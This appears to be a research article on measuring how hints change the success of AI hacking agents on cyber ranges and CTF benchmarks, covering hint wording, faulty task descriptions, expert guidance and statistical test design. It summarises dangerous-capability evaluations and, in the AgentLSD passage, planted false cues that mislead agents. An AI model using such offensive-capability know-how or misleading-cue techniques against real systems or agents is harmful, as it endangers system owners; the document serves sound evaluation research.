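These results predate GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have solved the institute's hardest range and may well solve some of these tests too.

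The zeros also differ in how high a success rate they rule out. On the certificate range, 16 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 17%. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted only nine of the hardest FrontierCyber challenges and failed them all, which is consistent with being able to solve up to 28% of such challenges. On the easier ones, it succeeded 19 times in 188.

Help would be easy to add on the ranges, because their designers know the solution. On the certificate range, an evaluator could supply a forged certificate and see which models can then redirect the traffic. On Doing Life, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reached step 21 of 23, so starting both models from there would test the last two steps directly. The long scenarios in CyScenarioBench are also good candidates. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved six of the 11, each solved one that the other didn't, and neither solved the remaining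 three. Giving both models a plan would test whether planning is what they lack.

Tests on real software are harder. In VulnLMP, OpenAI's test of long research campaigns against widely used programs, GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a complete exploit of the most serious kind. OpenAI says the model's main weakness was judging which leads to pursue. An expert could help by choosing among the leads the model has found, much as in expert best-of-N. The evaluator would have to record every such choice. OpenAI describes the existing campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time", and any redirection that indicates which leads are promising is already help.

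Evaluators may be unable to give reliable hints on FrontierCyber's hardest challenges. A hint has to come from someone who knows more about the solution than the agent does, and when the task is to find a flaw that nobody has found before, there may be no such person. An evaluator can still point the agent to a suspicious part of the program, but can't know beforehand whether this will help or mislead it.

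## How much does the result depend on how the hint is worded?

Two evaluators who want to disclose the same fact will usually write different sentences, and an agent may succeed with one and fail with the other. Suppose the internal service in the archive task runs on a machine called Maple, one of 16 in the network. An evaluator could disclose this in three ways:

- The internal service runs on Maple.
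- Maple is the machine that hosts the internal service.
- To find the internal service, look on Maple.

All three wordings disclose the same fact, so any difference in success between them comes from phrasing or chance. The hint "The service runs on a machine named after a tree" is less specific. If four of the 16 machines have tree names, it provides 2 bits of information while the name Maple provides 4, so an evaluator would expect success rates to differ.

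The order of the hints also matters. Agent A reaches a 50% success rate after one hint if the list starts with the credential, but after two if it starts with the location. The result depends too on when a hint is given and which route to the goal it assumes. Every writer has habits, such as naming tools or giving orders. These habits affect all of a writer's hints, so adding tasks doesn't average out their effect.

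### Rewording tasks for hacking agents

No published study appears to have reworded the hints given to hacking agents while keeping their content the same. The closest experiment reworded the tasks instead. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested agents on CTFs that require reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. They took the challenges each model had solved in a single attempt, paraphrased the descriptions by hand and ran the model once on the new versions. The table shows how far success fell from 100%.

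| Model | Easier set (picoCTF) | Harder set (NYU-CTF) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 points | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 points | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 5 points | 25 points |

These percentages come from few challenges. GPT-5's 25-point drop, for example, would be consistent with 5 failures in 20. The experiment also had no control in which the models reattempted the same challenges with the original text. Some of the original successes were probably lucky, so the models would fail some of those challenges on a second attempt whatever the wording. Suppose an agent solves half of a set of challenges 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If an evaluator keeps only the challenges the agent solved once and reruns them with the same wording, the agent will solve about 76% of them, a drop of 24 points.

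Real agents are about this inconsistent. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group of government AI institutes, ran two models repeatedly on 79 Intercode CTFs. One model solved 45 of them in some attempts but not others, and the other was inconsistent on 39. The paraphrases may therefore have lowered performance much less than the table suggests.

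Benkraouda and colleagues tested whether models remember published solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the easier challenges from the description alone, while no model did so on the harder set. Paraphrasing lowered scores less on the easier set, whereas a larger drop there would be expected if it worked by removing a cue to memory. This pattern is consistent with agents failing hard challenges by chance, although agents may also be more sensitive to wording when a task is hard.

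Seah and colleagues changed the general instructions instead of the task. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that asked for explicit reasoning and one that also contained a worked example. On Intercode, one model's score fell from 67.5% with the ordinary prompt to 62.0% with the reasoning prompt and 62.8% with the example added. The other model's score fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. On Cybench, no change exceeded 1.5 points. For the largest drop, the standard deviation between attempts was 5.5 points, about as large as the drop, so an evaluator who made one attempt with each prompt could easily have missed it.

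### Paraphrases in other tests

Experiments on single questions give more precise estimates. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six sets of multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning. The most harmful type of paraphrase lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with little reasoning allowed. Typing errors and similar changes to individual words lowered them by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that a model's rewording may make a question easier by standardising the language. Hints paraphrased by a model could be easier to follow than hints written by a person for the same reason.

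Small average losses can still change a ranking. Across all types of change, a single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. However, six models with close scores will often swap places, so this doesn't mean that a change in wording would reverse a given pair 63% of the time.

The best evidence for agents comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on web research and customer service tasks, with five runs of each task and five paraphrases of its instructions. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely. The paper measured this sensitivity by dividing the success rate with paraphrases by the success rate with the original instructions, capping the result at 1. A paraphrase that helps therefore counts the same as one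 that changes nothing. That cap would be a poor choice for hints, because an unusually helpful wording is also a problem.

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared paraphrases and synonyms with changes of presentation, such as reordering the text or changing its format. Across 68 combinations of model, test and agent software, paraphrases and synonyms changed the agent's answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes of presentation did. This suggests that evaluators should worry more about wording than layout. But a changed answer isn't always worse, because the agent may switch from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

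*SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) tested twelve styles of prompt for a coding agent and found success rates between 4% and 10%. None did better than the plain prompt. The styles probably differ less than this range suggests, because noise tends to widen the gap between the best and worst of twelve scores. One of the systems tested scored 6%, 8% and 6% in three runs under identical conditions.

It is unclear how far these results apply to hints. A model that misreads a multiple-choice question can't recover, while a hacking agent can test its reading of a hint against the target and try again. The agent also has the task description, so ignoring a badly worded hint loses it at most the hint's benefit, unless the hint misleads it. However, *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a misreading can carry over into an agent's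 later actions. The experiments give evaluators good reason to check a hint's wording, but no number for correcting a result on a cyber range.

### When the hint describes the wrong flaw

A hint can be clear and detailed but still wrong. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4.1 rephrased the developers' notes into the level 1 descriptions. It also filtered out flaws whose notes gave too little information about the location and cause or covered several fixes. People checked 300 cases and found that the filter's precision, the share of its selections that were correct, was 96%. That check concerned whether a note was informative enough, so a note that described a different flaw in detail could pass it.

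In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked whether each task's description, fix and two program versions matched the flaw behind the original crash report. They found inconsistencies in 338 tasks (22.4%). They also ran GLM-5.3 once on every task at level 1 and checked whether each successful input had triggered the intended flaw.

| Problem found in the task | Tasks | Passed the benchmark's check | Passed with the intended flaw |
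|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| "Fixed" version still has a flaw that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and fix both point to another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the fix is wrong | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

About 151 tasks, a tenth of the benchmark, have faulty descriptions. These are the 110 and 14 tasks in the table, plus 27 of the 205. Those 27 have descriptions so broad that they also fit a second flaw. In one task from nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic, the description names the wrong function.

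Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve. They make up 22% of the benchmark but 47% of GLM-5.3's failures (104 of 221). Some of those failures may have other causes. Ding and Wu didn't control for difficulty or type of flaw, and nobody has repaired the tasks and rerun the agent.

Errors in the descriptions also distort the comparison between help levels. At level 1, an agent with a wrong description has nothing to check it against. At level 2, it also gets the crash trace, which comes from the intended flaw and may reveal the mistake. Part of any gain from level 1 to level 2 may therefore come from correcting the description.

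Ding and Wu's labels contain some errors. A language model assessed every task twice, and the two assessments disagreed on 107 tasks, which human experts settled. In a blind review of 90 of the other 1,400 tasks, reviewers changed two labels. No one has independently checked the judgments about which flaw each input triggered.

### Correct hints that hurt and wrong hints that help

Accurate hints can lower success by changing how an agent works. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), agents had to retrieve six facts from a database. Hints about the database made the best model, Qwen3 235B, succeed less often. The model began to follow what it took to be the database's conventions instead of the literal instructions, and stopped looking at sample values to check its assumptions. A hacking agent told which service matters might likewise stop checking whether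 its attack on that service is working.

A vague hint can also mislead an agent. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), a weak hint gave part of an error's location, and a strong hint gave the full location and some guidance on the repair. Hints generally helped, but a weak hint sometimes led a model to make a harmful change to a column it would otherwise have left alone. More specific hints can therefore be safer, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that success rises steadily with specificity.

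*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 cases in which a model's answer about an image was correct without a hint and incorrect with one. Most often, the hint had directed the model to a prominent but irrelevant object. The next most common cases were ones in which the hint was useful but the model still changed to a wrong answer. Invented details appeared in only 6 cases. Some of these answers might have changed without any hint, and the same is possible when Liu and colleagues' agents score lower at a higher help level.

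Wrong hints don't always lower success. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave two web search agents a correct or incorrect candidate answer. The table shows their accuracy.

| Model | No hint | Wrong hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 29% | 26% | 46% |
| Nemotron | 13% | 19% | 34% |

Nemotron's gain from wrong hints may be chance, or any hint may have prompted it to search again, in which case part of its 21-point gain with correct hints did not depend on their content. An evaluator can test this by adding a condition with a false but plausible hint of the same length as the correct one. The same study also compared wrong hints from the user with identically worded ones from the agent's own side of the conversation. One model adopted the user's hints 7 points more often, and another adopted them 7 points less often. With 100 questions per model, chance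 could explain either difference.

The form of a hint can also affect how much harm it does when it is wrong. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models solving mathematics problems were given an answer either directly or as an equation that produced it. Correct hints helped about equally in both forms. When the equations were complex and wrong, the models often worked them into their reasoning, and accuracy fell.

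Misleading information affects some hacking agents far more than others. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) planted false cues in web CTFs, such as a notice giving the address of a fake administration page, without changing the correct solution. Cues that sent agents towards a false target typically reduced GPT-OSS 120B's successes by between half and two-thirds but had almost no effect on Gemma-4 31B. When agents still found the flag, the cues typically added 20 turns, so some of those successes would have been failures under a tighter turn limit. These cues appeared on the target's own pages. An agent has more reason to trust a hint from the evaluator, so a wrong hint could do more harm.

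### Experts who disagree about progress

In expert best-of-N, the result depends on the expert's judgement instead of the hint's wording. When experts disagree about which action makes progress, the bit total changes and the agent takes a different path, which makes the experts' later picks hard to compare.

Benkraouda and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how often such judgements differ. A human expert and a language model both judged whether an agent had understood particular aspects of a program, and they disagreed on 7 of 60 verdicts. The model was stricter in six of the seven. When software checked for concrete evidence instead, such as whether the agent had run a certain kind of tool, its verdict matched the expert's all 60 times. However, four of the seven disagreements came from a single run, and comparing a person with a model isn't the same as comparing two people.

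Even this rate would matter a great deal in expert best-of-N, because it amounts to 3.5 disagreements over 30 steps. If each one moves the stricter expert's pick from rank 1 to rank 3, that expert's total is 9 bits higher, and the implied success rate is about 500 times lower. An evaluator can measure this disagreement with little effort by asking several experts to choose independently from the same saved lists of proposals. Having each expert guide separate runs takes more work, but it also captures the effect of the different paths those runs take.

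### When wording reverses the order of two agents

Suppose an evaluator writes one hint in three wordings and runs two agents, C and D, 100 times with each.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 70% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Agent D | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

With wording 1, C is 20 points ahead, almost three times the difference that chance typically produces, but with wording 2, D is 20 points ahead. If the target is a 60% success rate, the hint is enough for only C with wording 1 and only D with the other two. An evaluator who had written only one version would have reported a clear result either way. OpenAI's rough plan separated its two GPT-5 models on three ranges, but a single plan condition can't show whether a differently worded plan would have done the same.

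D leads C by 10 points on average, but a few new wordings could easily put C ahead. D's lead was −20, 20 and 30 points with the three wordings, so the average has a standard error of about 15 points. If further wordings varied as much, it would take about 28 wordings in total to bring that error down to 5 points. If the evaluator instead pools all 300 runs per agent and ignores the wording, D's lead looks fairly reliable, because this calculation puts the typical gap from chance at only 4 points.

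Of the variation in the table, 15.8% comes from D doing better on average and 10.5% from some wordings being easier for both agents. The remaining 73.7% comes from the agents responding differently to the same wording. Evaluators who want to rank agents should look mainly at this last part, because a wording that helps every agent equally changes the scores but not the order. With 100 runs per cell, chance would explain only about 7% of this last part.

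### A test of robustness

A fuller test has several tasks, several writers, at least two wordings from each writer and repeated runs of every combination. All agents should get the same tasks and wordings. A statistical model can then divide the results:

score = agent + task + writer + wording + (agent × wording) + chance.

The product sign stands for how a particular agent responds to a particular wording, beyond the average effects of the agent and the wording. The model can include similar terms for tasks and writers, since an agent may respond well to one writer's style on every task.

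A second person should compare the versions of the hint before the runs and list the facts each one discloses, because a careless paraphrase may change how specific the hint is. Romanou and colleagues used a language model for this check and had people review the riskiest changes. Of the cases judged, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Someone should also try to complete the task using the hint, a check that might have caught some of CyberGym's wrong descriptions.

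With a fixed number of runs, more wordings are better than more repeats. If an agent gets w wordings with r runs each, the variance of its average score is

σ²(wording)/w + σ²(chance)/(w × r).

The total number of runs, w × r, determines the second term, so only more wordings reduce the first. Suppose success varies between wordings by 15 points and the agent succeeds about half the time, so that a single run has a standard deviation of 50 points. Thirty runs on one task then give the following errors:

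| Wordings | Runs of each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 17.6 points |
| 3 | 10 | 12.6 points |
| 6 | 5 | 11.0 points |
| 30 | 1 | 9.5 points |

With thirty runs, using a different wording for each gives the most accurate average but can't separate the effect of wording from chance. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of some models' variation to changes in the prompt, but treat these figures as upper limits because they ran each version only once. Six wordings with five runs each is a reasonable compromise. The test works best with a hint that gives a moderate success rate.

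Existing analyses suggest that tasks will account for much of the variation. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), differences between tasks in the same benchmark explained about 33% of the variation in agents' results, differences between benchmarks explained 26%, and 24% remained unexplained. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also left about a quarter unexplained, and reruns explained only about 1%. That 1% covers reruns that were better or worse across a whole test. If an agent gets a question right in one run and wrong in the next, that difference probably falls into the unexplained quarter, so the small figure doesn't mean that one attempt per task is enough.

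The cost depends on the tasks. A test with two agents, 20 tasks, three writers, two wordings per writer and five runs of each combination takes 1,200 runs. Benkraouda and colleagues limited most of their runs to $3 per challenge, and at that limit the test would cost at most $3,600. A full-length attempt on one of the AI Security Institute's ranges costs $3,000 or more, so the same test there would cost at least $3.6 million. Evaluators could instead test their wordings on cheap tasks and run only two or three versions on an expensive range. This would detect large reversals like the one between C and D but miss smaller ones.

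### What to report

Readers can't judge a measurement of help without knowing what the agent received. A report should give:

- **The hint text:** every version word for word, its place in the prompt, and who or what wrote it.
- **When it was written:** whether the writer had already seen an agent attempt the task.
- **The release rule:** when the agent received each hint, and whether it continued the same run or started again.
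- **The budget:** the limits on tokens, steps and time in each condition, with and without help.
- **The attempts:** the number of runs and successes for every combination of agent, task and wording, including refusals and crashed runs.
- **The selection:** every version the evaluator tried, including those left out of the main result.

The last item matters because picking the best of several prompts inflates the score. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports a CTF agent's results with the best of six versions of its prompt. Suppose six prompts are equally good and each gives the agent an independent 50% chance of solving each of 20 challenges. The best of the six will then score about 64% on average. Choosing the prompt on one set of challenges and measuring success on another avoids this error.

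Publishing a hint can spoil the task, because later models may train on the text. An evaluator who plans to reuse a range can give the full text to outside reviewers now and publish it after retiring the range.
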